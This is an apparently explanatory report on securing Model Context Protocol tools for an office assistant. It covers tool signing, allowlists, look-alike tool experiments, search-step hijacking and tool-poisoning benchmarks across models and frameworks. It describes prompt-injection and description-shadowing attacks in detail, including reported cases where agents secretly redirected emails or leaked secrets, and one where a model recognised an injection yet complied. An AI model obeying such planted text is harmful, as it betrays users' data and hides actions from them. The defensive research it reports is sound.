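The design treats a published version as fixed. If the mail provider wants the tool to read messages as well as send them, it must add the permission, raise the version number and sign again. The employee then sees the new request before the tool runs. The paper's sample code, however, lets an employee approve altered content under an old version number, and employees who are used to clicking "allow" may well do so. Refusing the tool until the provider explains the change would be safer.

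A second form of ETDI uses OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. An identity provider, a service that verifies identities like a company's single sign-on system, issues a signed token naming the tool and its version. Clients then trust a few identity providers instead of managing a key for every tool supplier. The provider can also cancel a token if something goes wrong.

The paper's last addition is a policy engine, a program that decides whether to permit each call. The decision depends on the tool making the request, the action, its target, and circumstances such as the user's department or the time of day. The company could use it to allow only the sales team to email outside addresses with `send_email`. Each decision adds some delay, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

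The evidence for ETDI is limited so far. Bhatt and colleagues published a modified MCP software development kit to show that the idea is feasible, but they base their security analysis on the design alone. They do not report how many attacks the system stopped, how much it slowed calls, or whether users understood the approval requests.

### A wider identity system: OpenAgenet

*OpenAgenet*, Jinliang Xu's design from November 2026, starts with the identity of the server. A provider creates a decentralised identifier (DID) linked to a key that the provider holds, then uses the key to prove to a registration service that it controls the server's entry. A central "Root platform" verifies the submission and adds its own signed proof of publication, and search services index the result.

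Before an agent's software calls a server it found this way, it looks up the DID, confirms who controls it, verifies the registration credential and the Root platform's proof, and checks that nobody has suspended or revoked the entry. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), an earlier document from the same project, adds that the client should then bind the MCP server's web address to the verified identity. After that, MCP handles the tool call as usual.

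Each tool record includes the tool's server, package version and content digest, so the company's `send_email` and the calculator's copy remain separate records even if their descriptions are identical. ETDI protects much of the same information but focuses on what one client should accept, while OpenAgenet also covers how a client finds a server and receives updates on its status.

That wider scope means trusting more organisations, above all whoever runs the Root platform. Xu calls the system an evolving reference architecture whose unfinished work includes coordination between several Root platforms and use across organisations. A company could copy the tool record format today without joining the network.

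### What a signature leaves open

The calculator company could sign its own `send_email` with its own key, and the signature would be valid because the company did publish that tool. To stop the attack, the client also needs a rule about which provider may offer a tool with that name, or at least a way to keep the two providers' tools separate. The company could also sign a description of `add` that contains directions for using the mail tool, and the signature would protect those directions from alteration.

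A signed description can also be wrong. Signatures would have left in place every mismatch between description and code that Shi and colleagues found.

The largest gap is that ETDI cannot reliably detect changes to a remote server's code. It lets a provider include a hash of the tool's API contract, a document listing the requests that a service accepts and the answers it returns, so that a new contract forces a new version. But the code can change while the contract stays the same, as in the paper's example of a rug pull, where a wallpaper tool begins to upload financial documents while still labeled version 1.0. ETDI's rules require a new version for such a change, but a dishonest provider can ignore them, and the client would see the same validly signed definition as before. The permissions in that definition would help only if something else, such as a sandbox, kept the tool out of the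 Documents folder.

Even for software that runs locally, the same version number does not guarantee the same behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that three tools behaved differently after their servers were reinstalled at the same recorded versions.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that ETDI "effectively mitigates" both impersonation and rug pulls. Their argument about impersonation is good, provided that clients hold the right public keys, because an impostor can't forge the provider's signature without stealing its private key. Their argument about rug pulls covers changes to a tool's definition but not hidden changes to its code.

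Signing can help hold providers accountable. If a signed description contains an attack, the provider cannot easily deny having published it, and investigators have a name to start from. An operator can also revoke trust in the provider's key and block all of its tools together, including any that would be missed by blocking names one at a time. Accountability works best against a provider with a reputation to lose, though, since an anonymous attacker can buy another domain and create another key.

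Revocation also has to reach the machines that run the tools. According to the FAQ for the official Model Context Protocol registry, publishers can't delete their own servers or change a version's details after publication. The maintainers can remove a malicious entry, but they expect marketplaces to fetch updates only about once an hour. Removing a listing doesn't uninstall the server from an employee's computer, so a company needs its own way to switch a server off.

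If a thief copies the mail provider's private key, the thief's tools will pass every signature check until somebody revokes the key. Providers therefore have to store keys safely, replace them from time to time and remove the old ones. The official registry accepts any valid key it finds in a domain's DNS settings, so an old key stays usable until the provider deletes its record.

Adoption may be the harder problem. A client that blocks unsigned tools is of little use while few providers sign their tools, and a client that accepts them lets an attacker leave the signature off. A company can start by requiring signatures for its own tools, because it controls both the tools and the clients. The protocol's maintainers are working on identity, but *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes work that centres on helping servers recognise agents, not on helping agents recognise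 a tool's provider.

### Allowlists and private registries

Without waiting for signatures, a company can keep an allowlist, a list of approved servers, and have the host or gateway refuse everything else. An entry containing only the name `company-mail` would match any server with that label, so a better entry gives the exact web address of a remote server, or the package source, version and hash of a local one. Allowlist software is starting to support this. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of software packages, includes a GitHub package for enforcing company allowlists. The package's keywords include "fingerprint" and "sha256", a common type of hash.

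A private registry does the same job for a larger organisation. An administrator runs a catalogue of servers for employees to choose from and decides who may add to it. The office assistant's mail and file servers belong in a private registry because the official one does not accept servers on private networks, and the Model Context Protocol project advises companies to list them privately.

JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes how a commercial registry checks servers. Before listing a company's own local server, the registry confirms that the package exists in the company's repository, that the repository belongs to the right project, and that the person adding it has permission to use both. It scans public servers for known vulnerabilities before an administrator allows them for a project. For custom remote servers, the documented checks cover the format of the address and headers,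 so the administrator has to find out separately who runs the service.

Companies can also rely partly on servers that someone else has selected. Anthropic reviews the servers in its directory when developers submit them and again afterwards. Docker (2025) links each server it builds to a Git commit, an exact snapshot of the source code, so a reviewer can see which code a release came from.

Registries that vet their entries more closely usually list fewer of them. The security company UpGuard counted 57 entries in GitHub's curated registry, all from established providers, compared with more than 3,500 on Smithery. In a sample of 847 Smithery servers, 8% carried the badge that marks an official vendor. A server without the badge may be legitimate, but the reviewer has to establish who runs it.

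The reviewer can now replace the "claimed" provider in each of the office assistant's inventory records with a verified one, and note the evidence and the date. For the mail server, the evidence would be its entry in the private registry and confirmation from the IT department. For the calculator, it would be a verified namespace and a match between the listed package and the installed one. The model may still choose the wrong `send_email` even when both providers are verified.

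## Testing which tool the model picks when two look alike

Suppose the office assistant's list contains both the company's `send_email` and the calculator server's copy. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect that a good model will work out which one to use. When the copy closely resembled the original, most models called the attacker's tool most of the time, and the most cautious model usually stopped to ask the user instead of picking the right tool.

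A reviewer can run the same kind of test on the company's own agent. The method is simple, but a clean result from a small test is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### One honest server and one hostile one

The most careful measurement so far is the misbinding experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues. Their honest server offered one tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and saves it to a chosen destination. The hostile server also offered one tool, and the researchers varied three parts of its definition:

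- The name was either an exact copy or a name from an unrelated field.
- The description covered an unrelated task, copied the honest tool's description exactly, or copied its meaning and added claims of official approval and security.
- The schema either accepted the same arguments as the honest tool or asked for unrelated ones.

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. For each one, the researchers gave five models ten differently worded requests for the same job and ran each request five times in separate sessions. That is 50 runs per model and combination, or 3,000 in all. Five of the requests used everyday wording, and the other five stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The researchers identified the provider from the server that received the call, because the tool names could be identical.

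In each run, the model called the attacker's tool (A), called the legitimate tool (L), asked for clarification or declined to choose (C), or failed to run any tool (F). The main measure is the wrong-provider rate, A / (A + L + C + F), which the paper calls the violation rate.

The table gives the wrong-provider rate for six of the combinations and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the model asked the user. No run failed, so the model picked the legitimate tool in all the remaining runs.

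| Hostile tool's name, description and schema | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact, unrelated, unrelated | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) | 0.4% |
| Exact, unrelated, matching | 28% | 40% | 12% | 60% (22%) | 0% (22%) | 28% |
| Exact, copied, unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) | 0% |
| Exact, copied, matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) | 78% |
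| Exact, claims authority, matching | 100% | 100% | 96% | 70% (30%) | 26% (74%) | 78% |
| Unrelated, claims authority, matching | 50% | 20% | 4% | 42% (56%) | 0% (22%) | 23% |

In four of the other six combinations, all with unrelated names, every model called the legitimate tool every time.

A matching name alone was almost never enough to make a model call the hostile tool. When the tool had the right name but an unrelated description and schema, it received one call in 250 runs across the five models.

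The schema made the largest difference. With an exact name and a copied description, the average rate rose from 0% to 78% when the hostile tool accepted the right arguments. The low rates are somewhat reassuring about accidental collisions, but not about attackers, who can copy the schema too.

With a perfect copy, the legitimate tool did not receive a single call in 250 runs. The two definitions were identical, so their text gave the models no reason to prefer either provider. Something else must have determined the choice, perhaps the order of the tools in the list or the way the client matches a duplicated name to a server. Li and Gao found that Cursor ran whichever same-named tool came first, which shows how order can decide the outcome. The experiment did not test the effect of order, so it is unclear whether the models or the client produced the 100% rates. With the servers in the opposite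 order, the same copy might have received far fewer calls. Even requests that stressed the intended provider did not help GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max or DeepSeek V3.

Claude Sonnet 5 handled the perfect copy differently, asking the user in 94% of runs and calling the attacker's tool in 6%. Asking is much safer than a silent mistake, and the researchers do not count it as a success for the attacker. But the model still hasn't identified the right provider. The employee can answer well only if the model tells them who supplies each tool, and an assistant that works overnight has nobody to ask. When the description included a claim of official approval, Claude called the attacker's tool in 26% of runs.

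An attacker doesn't even need to copy the name. In the last row of the table, the hostile tool had an unrelated name, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro called the legitimate tool in only one of 50 runs. A check for duplicate or similar names would miss this tool. Comparing descriptions might catch it, because the version that claims authority still describes the same job.

The researchers also tried one, three, five and ten hostile tools at once, using slightly different names where the client did not allow duplicates. The extra tools mattered most where a single one had little effect. With a copied name and description but unrelated arguments, GPT-5.4's wrong-provider rate rose from 0% with one hostile tool to 34% with ten, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from asking in 22% of runs to asking in all of them. But with a copied name, an unrelated description and a matching schema, the wrong-provider rate rose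 from 40% to 100% for Qwen3.7 Max and fell from 28% to 0% for DeepSeek V3.

All of these rates come from one task and one test client, and some of the models were already old. DeepSeek V3 first appeared in late 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The rates are therefore a poor forecast for any particular company's agent, which is a good reason to test that agent directly.

### Stable and wrong

Anbiaee and colleagues separately measured how consistently an agent chooses the same provider, which they call "resolved binding stability". Each request was run five times, giving four pairs of consecutive runs. A pair counts as stable if both runs called a tool and reached the same provider. The score is the share of stable pairs, averaged over the ten requests.

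With the perfect copy, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 all scored 100% on stability because they called the attacker's tool every time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero because it asked a question instead of choosing a provider. The stability score is useful only alongside the wrong-provider rate, because on its own it ranks the three models that always sent the data to the attacker above the one that asked.

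Stability can also reveal a weakness in the test. When the hostile tool had an unrelated name, a description that claimed authority and a matching schema, Qwen3.7 Max had a wrong-provider rate of 20% and a stability of 100%, so two of the ten requests always went to the hostile tool and the other eight never did. A reviewer who had run a single request 50 times would have reported a rate of either 0% or 100%, depending on the request.

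### How many runs a clean result needs

Suppose the reviewer gives the office assistant 50 requests and the calculator server's copy receives no calls. An attack that works one time in 30 could easily produce the same result by chance, so the reviewer needs to know how high the attack's true success rate could be.

Anbiaee and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit an observed result. For k wrong calls in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

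```text
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width. When k is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z² / (n + z²). Since z² is about 3.84, 50 clean runs give 3.84 / 53.84, or about 7%. For 250 clean runs, the upper end is 3.84 / 253.84, or about 1.5%. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range from 0% to 0% in both cases, which is far too confident.)

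A test with 50 clean runs cannot rule out a 7% rate. If the office assistant sends 200 emails a day, about 14 of them would go to the calculator company at that rate.

| Clean runs | Highest true rate that still fits |
|---:|---:|
| 15 | 20% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 189 | 2% |
| 250 | 1.5% |
| 381 | 1% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but Qwen3.7 Max's result shows that repeats of one request may not be. If repeats always agree, ten requests run five times each provide only ten independent results, and the upper limit after a clean test is then 28% instead of 7%. A reviewer will therefore learn more from 50 different requests than from ten requests run five times each. A few repeats are still useful for measuring stability.

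The reviewer should also vary the hostile tool. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 had a wrong-provider rate of 4% when the attacker's tool had an unrelated name, a matching schema and a description that claimed authority. When the researchers tried five unrelated names, the average rate rose to 25%. One name drew no wrong calls, so a test using only that name would have made the model look safe.

It takes far fewer runs to show that a setup is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If the attacker's tool receives all 15 calls in a test of 15, the same formula puts the true rate at 80% or higher. It makes sense to start with a small test, fix whatever it finds, and do hundreds of runs only on a setup that passes. For a tool that looks up public web pages, 73 clean runs with different requests may be enough. For `send_email`, anything short of the 381 clean runs that bring the limit down to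 1% would be a poor standard, and even that limit allows two misdirected emails a day.

### Why other benchmarks report different rates

Two broader security benchmarks also include look-alike tools, and their results for individual models run from 0% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from what they count as a success.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack on three products: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. In one test, a malicious tool had nearly the same name as a genuine one, and all three products chose the malicious tool in all 15 runs. Attacks also succeeded every time when the attacker copied a server's name, and when a malicious tool's description closely matched the user's request.

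These results resemble those for the perfect copy in the misbinding experiment. In an example from Cursor, the two competing tools had identical descriptions, and when the researchers asked about the choice, Cursor replied that it had been arbitrary. But the choice cannot have been random, because a fair coin would pick the malicious tool 15 times in a row only about once in 33,000 attempts. Yang and colleagues suspect that Cursor has a default order of priority, which would fit with the suspicion that list order may have mattered in the other experiment. Unlike Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.5 never refused the look-alike in Claude Desktop. A company cannot assume that if one model is cautious, related models will be too, or that the same model will be cautious in another product.

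The 100% rate for copied server names is harder to interpret because at least one tool in that test also had an instruction in its description about when to prefer it. Yang and colleagues also tested two add-on defences against the copied tool name. Neither made any difference on Claude Desktop or Cursor. On OpenAI's platform, the attack still succeeded in 40% of runs with one defence and 67% with the other.

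Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, report a much lower success rate for name collisions, averaging 14.6%. They added `_v1` to a genuine tool's name, kept its description, and offered both versions to ten models. But they counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the malicious `_v1` tool and then carried out a harmful instruction contained in the false error message it returned.

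GPT-5's 0% score on this test is almost no evidence about which tool it chose. The attack also requires the model to obey a false error message after choosing the tool, and GPT-5 did that in only 1.3% of runs in a separate test with no competing tool. The attack would therefore nearly always fail at that later step, whichever tool GPT-5 picked.

The same problem is easier to see in the benchmark's test of preference, where the researchers added a sentence of extravagant praise to the malicious tool's description. Against GPT-5, this attack succeeded in 1.25% of runs when combined with the false error message and in 86.25% when combined with a request for an unnecessary argument, the model's name. The second combination can work only if the agent calls the praised tool, so GPT-5 must have called it in at least 86.25% of those runs. The pattern was reversed for GPT-4o mini, with success rates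 of 50% for the false error and 5% for the extra argument.

| Study | How the hostile tool resembled the real one | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Same name, description and schema | The attacker's server received the call | 6% to 100%, average 78% |
| Yang and colleagues | Nearly the same name | The product chose the malicious tool | 100% on all three products |
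| Zhang and colleagues | Name with a suffix, same description | The agent chose the tool and then obeyed its harmful instruction | 0% to 35%, average 14.6% |

A reviewer testing whether the model picks the right provider should use the first definition of success. What the agent does after a wrong call is also worth recording, but in a separate column, because the calculator company already has the message to Dana by the time the malicious `send_email` returns its reply.

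Technical errors also need their own column. In another test by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's platform recorded no successful attacks and no refusals, because the attempts failed on incorrect file paths. Without the refusal rate, the 0% attack success rate would have looked like good security.

The two benchmarks also cover older models. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025.

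### Attacks on the search step

In all of these experiments, the model could see both tools. An agent with access to thousands of tools often doesn't show the model every definition, because they would not fit in its context or would cost too much to process. Instead, a search program first compares the request with every tool's text, usually through embeddings, and passes the closest few matches to the model. The attacker's tool has to be among these matches before the model can pick it.

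Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* that a single planted tool can do both. Their attack, ToolHijacker, automatically writes the planted tool's description. It needs no access to the target's model, search program or list of tools, because it develops the description using substitutes that the attacker has set up.

The researchers planted one such tool in a library of 9,650 genuine ones and tried 700 requests, with 100 wordings for each of seven tasks. Two versions of the attack put the planted tool in the top five search results for 95% and 97% of requests. GPT-4o then chose it for about 85% of requests with the first version and 84% with the second. Without the planted tool, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool 98% of the time. A large registry therefore offers little protection, because the search step removes most of the genuine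 tools before the model chooses.

Shortening the shortlist did not help much. In a smaller test with one task, GPT-4o chose the planted tool for around 96% to 99% of requests when the shortlist held more than three entries, and for 89% when it held only one. With one entry, the model has nothing to compare, so the search program in effect makes the choice.

An attacker has to get the planted tool onto the shortlist and then separately get the model to choose it. When the researchers kept only the part of the description written for the search program, the tool reached every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it for at most 5% of requests. A company that logs both the shortlist and the final call can see which step went wrong.

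A model that ignores a reviewer's quick look-alike may still pick one made by a more determined attacker. In ToolHijacker's tests on a smaller library of 199 tools, five simpler, handwritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 0.4% to 32% of attempts, while the better version of ToolHijacker succeeded in 96%.

The defences that Shi and colleagues tried were weak. Two models specially trained to ignore planted instructions still chose the hostile tool for at least 87% of requests. The team also tested three automatic detectors on seven planted descriptions in each library. At best, a detector caught three of the seven.

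The models in these tests ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-4o and others from 2024. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) report that a newer attack on tool choice succeeded 83% of the time on average, and up to 92% against GPT-5.

### Testing the office assistant

The earlier check with two harmless servers showed how a client handles duplicate names. The reviewer can extend it to test which tool the model picks.

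1. Set up a test mailbox and a second server that offers a harmless `send_email`. The copy should only record the call and return a reply like the real tool's.
2. Run the requests with the genuine tool alone. This shows how often the assistant fails without any attack.
3. Add the copy in at least three forms: the same name with an unrelated description and schema, a full copy, and a different name with a description that claims to be the official mail tool.
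4. Use requests in employees' own words, with as few repeats as possible, and start a new session for each run.
5. Connect the servers in one order for half of the runs and in the opposite order for the other half.
6. Record which server received the call, or whether the assistant asked, failed or did nothing. If there is a search step, save the shortlist too.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the client or the assistant's standing instructions.

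The reviewer should decide in advance what result would be acceptable. The reviewer should also report each form of the copy separately, because averaging a harmless form with a dangerous one can hide the danger. In the misbinding experiment, GPT-5.4 had a wrong-provider rate of 100% for the perfect copy but only about 18% across all 12 combinations.

A good result applies only to the copies and requests tested. For tools that can do serious harm, it is safer not to let the model choose. Shen and colleagues recommend fixing the choice of tool by policy and limiting the candidates to a trusted subset before ranking them. They also suggest asking for the user's explicit consent before anything overrides the automatic choice in a sensitive operation, and watching for unexpected changes in which tools the model selects.

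For the office assistant, the company could allow only its own mail server to supply an email-sending tool, and have the client check the verified provider as well as the name. The host would then remove the calculator server's `send_email` before the model saw it. But the calculator's `add` would stay on the list, and its description could still change how the model uses the genuine mail tool.

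## Descriptions that change how other tools are used

In description shadowing, the attack is entirely in the tool's description. A calculator tool can have an accurate name, a correct input schema and code that adds numbers, and its description can still redirect the company's email.

Suppose the calculator company has added directions about `send_email` to the description of `add`. The employee then asks the assistant to mail the March total to Dana. The model decides that it needs `send_email` and fills in the arguments using everything in its context, including the employee's request, the mail tool's own description and the calculator company's directions. If it follows those directions, the company's mail server may receive a call like this one:

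```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "relay@example.net", "body": "March total: 4,310" }
}
```

The software that handles this call would not normally block it, because the client has chosen the right server, the arguments fit the schema, and the mail server has permission to email outside addresses.

The model cannot reliably tell which text to obey, because honest descriptions also contain instructions, sometimes about other tools, such as advice to find a file with a search tool before opening it. Microsoft's incident response team wrote in June 2026 that an agent cannot distinguish its owner's instructions from malicious ones inserted by a maintainer further up the supply chain. The team therefore advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

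A new recipient is fairly obvious, but an attacker can make subtler changes. Shen and colleagues give the example of adding a blind-copy address, so that Dana still receives the message as usual. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mention file paths, stock tickers and account identifiers. If a payment tool receives the wrong account number, its log will show an ordinary payment by a trusted tool.

### The email experiment

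Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025 with two experiments on the code editor Cursor.

In one experiment, a malicious server offered an `add` tool with an extra text argument. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files and pass their contents in that argument. One file held Cursor's server settings, which often include passwords for other services, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval dialog hid most of the argument, even when expanded.

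In the other experiment, malicious text in one tool's description changed how the agent used another tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a bogus tool for adding numbers. In the bogus tool's description, they gave a false technical reason for sending every email to the attacker's address and told the model not to mention this to the user. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

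The file theft depended on a call to `add`, but the email attack did not. Requiring approval for every call to the calculator server would therefore not have stopped the email attack, but removing the server from the session would have.

Invariant Labs did not report how often either attack worked. Its experiments showed that description shadowing was possible in a widely used product, but a company choosing a model or framework also needs success rates.

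### Text that acts before any call

The same month, the security company Trail of Bits explained in *Jumping the line* that the usual safeguards do little against this kind of attack because a server can influence the model as soon as the client loads its tool descriptions, before anyone calls any of its tools.

In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a tool description instructed the model to put an extra command before every command it ran, and gave a false reason for doing so. The extra command opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. Trail of Bits reports that the products and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

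According to Trail of Bits, this undermines both user consent and the isolation between servers. The principles in the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification call for the user's explicit consent before a host invokes any tool, but a description takes effect even if its tool is never invoked. The calculator server cannot contact the mail server directly, but the model reads the calculator's description and then writes the call to the mail server.

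Approval prompts can still help. The employee never has to approve the calculator, but the host can ask them to approve the email, and they can refuse if the prompt shows the wrong recipient. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, partly to prevent data theft. It also recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, but it doesn't recommend the same for tool descriptions.

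Trail of Bits doubts that people are much of a safeguard. Many coding tools let users approve commands automatically, and people often ask an assistant for help with subjects they don't know well. An employee will probably recognise that an address isn't Dana's, but may not notice a harmful addition to a long command. Trail of Bits also suggests that, even without a tool call, a description could lead the model to write insecure code or play down security alerts, although it doesn't report testing either.

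### A test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a study by two researchers at the software company Dynatrace, provides the best evidence on how often such text works. The researchers wanted to know whether agent frameworks, which are software libraries that connect a model to tools, add any protection of their own. They ran the same attacks on the same models through 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, which they count as the twelfth.

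Each test connected an agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one. The legitimate server had three tools for working with files and two, `http_get` and `http_post`, for contacting web addresses. The malicious server offered tools whose text contained an attack. The agent had a harmless task and access to a folder with a planted secret. In most scenarios, the attack was designed to make the agent send the secret to a "canary" server, a decoy that recorded every request it received.

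Of the 45 attack scenarios, 26 put the malicious text in a tool's description, and the others used places such as input schemas and tool results. Combining the scenarios with 12 frameworks and 18 models gave 9,720 possible runs. Some runs ended in technical errors, and four frameworks could not run GPT-5.5, which left 9,215 valid runs.

A run counted as a successful attack if either of two independent checks found evidence. One examined the tool calls that the agent sent, looking for the canary's address, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file. The other looked for requests in the canary server's log. Calls that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count. The researchers also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict.

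The attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9%. The strength of the evidence varied:

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The secret reached the canary server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted the canary server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent an incriminating tool call, but the canary server recorded nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

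The confirmed theft rate of 2.8% is much lower than the headline rate, but it understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent put the canary's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that recorded the call without contacting the canary, but in a real attack the call would already have reached the attacker's server. Another 290 runs are weaker evidence of harm because the agent only read the planted file.

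The agent contacted the canary in 742 runs, about 8% of all valid runs. These runs are the most relevant to description shadowing because only the legitimate server's two web tools could reach the canary, so each time the agent used a trusted tool for the attacker's purpose. The influence did not always come from a description, since some scenarios put the text elsewhere.

The researchers ran all the tests twice. The overall success rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same verdict both times.

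### Differences between models

The choice of model made the largest difference. This table shows 12 of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
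| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 followed the attacker's instructions about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company invests in training its models to resist attacks, though they did not test this.

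Claude Fable 5's rate leaves out runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. If all of those runs counted as successful attacks, the rate would be 13.5%. That is a worst case, since a blocked request doesn't leak anything, though it also doesn't complete the employee's task.

A low rate can also have causes other than resistance. The researchers did not measure how often each model completed the harmless task without an attack. A model that often fails to carry out several tool calls in a row would look safer than it is.

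In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection (an attempt to plant instructions in material the model reads) but still made the tool call the attacker wanted. A monitoring system that reads only the model's written comments could record these failures as refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 runs but explicitly refused in only 17 of them, so in most cases it didn't warn the user that a connected server was hostile. Claude Opus 4.8 was more informative, citing the malicious description in 223 refusals.

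### Why most frameworks scored the same

Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was OpenAI's interface with no framework, at 25.3%, so the eight frameworks in this group added almost no protection on average. If all nine had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 91% of the time. The researchers treat that figure as descriptive because every framework faced the same models and scenarios, so the results are not independent.

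They also inspected the code and found that every framework passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them. The three setups with unusual rates differed for other reasons:

| Framework | Attack success rate | Main reason |
|---|---:|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It rejected malicious tools that reused a trusted name |
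| smolagents | 34.4% | It presented tools to the model as Python code |

Pydantic AI refuses to register a tool with the same name as an existing one, which protects against only some attacks. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, so 250 runs counted as resistant before the model had received anything. In the remaining 492 runs, the attack succeeded 123 times (25%), about the same rate as in the other frameworks. The rule stops name shadowing that uses an exact copy of a name, but it would admit a calculator tool called `add` whatever its description contained.

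AG2's low rate is harder to interpret. The canary server received no requests from AG2 with any model. The models still wrote the malicious calls, but the part of AG2 that carries out calls rarely completed them. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because a different setup could let the same calls through. They also did not test whether AG2 would have completed a legitimate request to send data to a website.

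With smolagents, the model calls tools by writing Python code, and the tool descriptions appear as documentation inside that code. The researchers suggest that safety training based on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format, which would explain the higher rate, but they did not test this separately.

The averages also don't show how much individual models varied. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 did not vary. A company should therefore test the exact combination of model and framework it plans to use.

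Part of the result depends on how the researchers connected the servers. For LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, they combined the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool whenever two names matched, because the connecting software would otherwise fail or drop one of the tools. These five frameworks started the 14 scenarios with duplicate names with the attacker's tool already in place. An ordinary installation might have behaved differently.

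### What the shadowing rate covers

One of the 45 scenarios is labeled "semantic shadowing". It succeeded in 29 of 208 valid runs (13.9%), compared with 27.2% for the large group of attacks that put instructions directly in a description. With smolagents, its success rate was 47.1%, but this is based on fewer than 20 runs.

The 13.9% figure comes from one scenario with fixed wording, so it is not a general success rate for description shadowing. The scenario also tests only whether the model acts on a claim in the text. Shaikh and Montaruli include it among four scenarios whose descriptions refer to a technical mechanism, such as registering new tools during a session, that the test did not run.

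Other scenarios fit the definition of description shadowing but aren't labeled that way. In one kind, a malicious tool's description contains an instruction to send the planted file through a legitimate tool before answering the user. The most successful attacks named a real tool, gave a destination and offered a plausible reason. The class with the highest success rate, 51.9%, was "parameter binding", which concerns the arguments that the model gives a tool. Text in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time, while text hidden in invisible characters never worked.

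None of this measures subtler changes very well, because the checks were mainly for the planted secret and the canary's address. If a description had led the model to enter the wrong account number or omit a sentence from an email, neither check would have detected it.

The tests were also single-turn, meaning that the user made one request and the agent worked until it finished. The office assistant might keep the calculator's description in its context all day, through dozens of requests. That gives the attack more opportunities, but the study can't show whether the model becomes more or less likely to follow the text as the conversation goes on.

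The low rates for the best models need the most caution. The scenarios came from published techniques, so companies may have trained their models on similar examples, and the researchers did not adapt the wording to each model, as a determined attacker would. ToolHijacker, which tuned its text automatically, worked far better against GPT-4o than simple handwritten attacks did. The results are also from July 2026, and eight of the 18 models had no fixed version number, so their providers could have changed them since.

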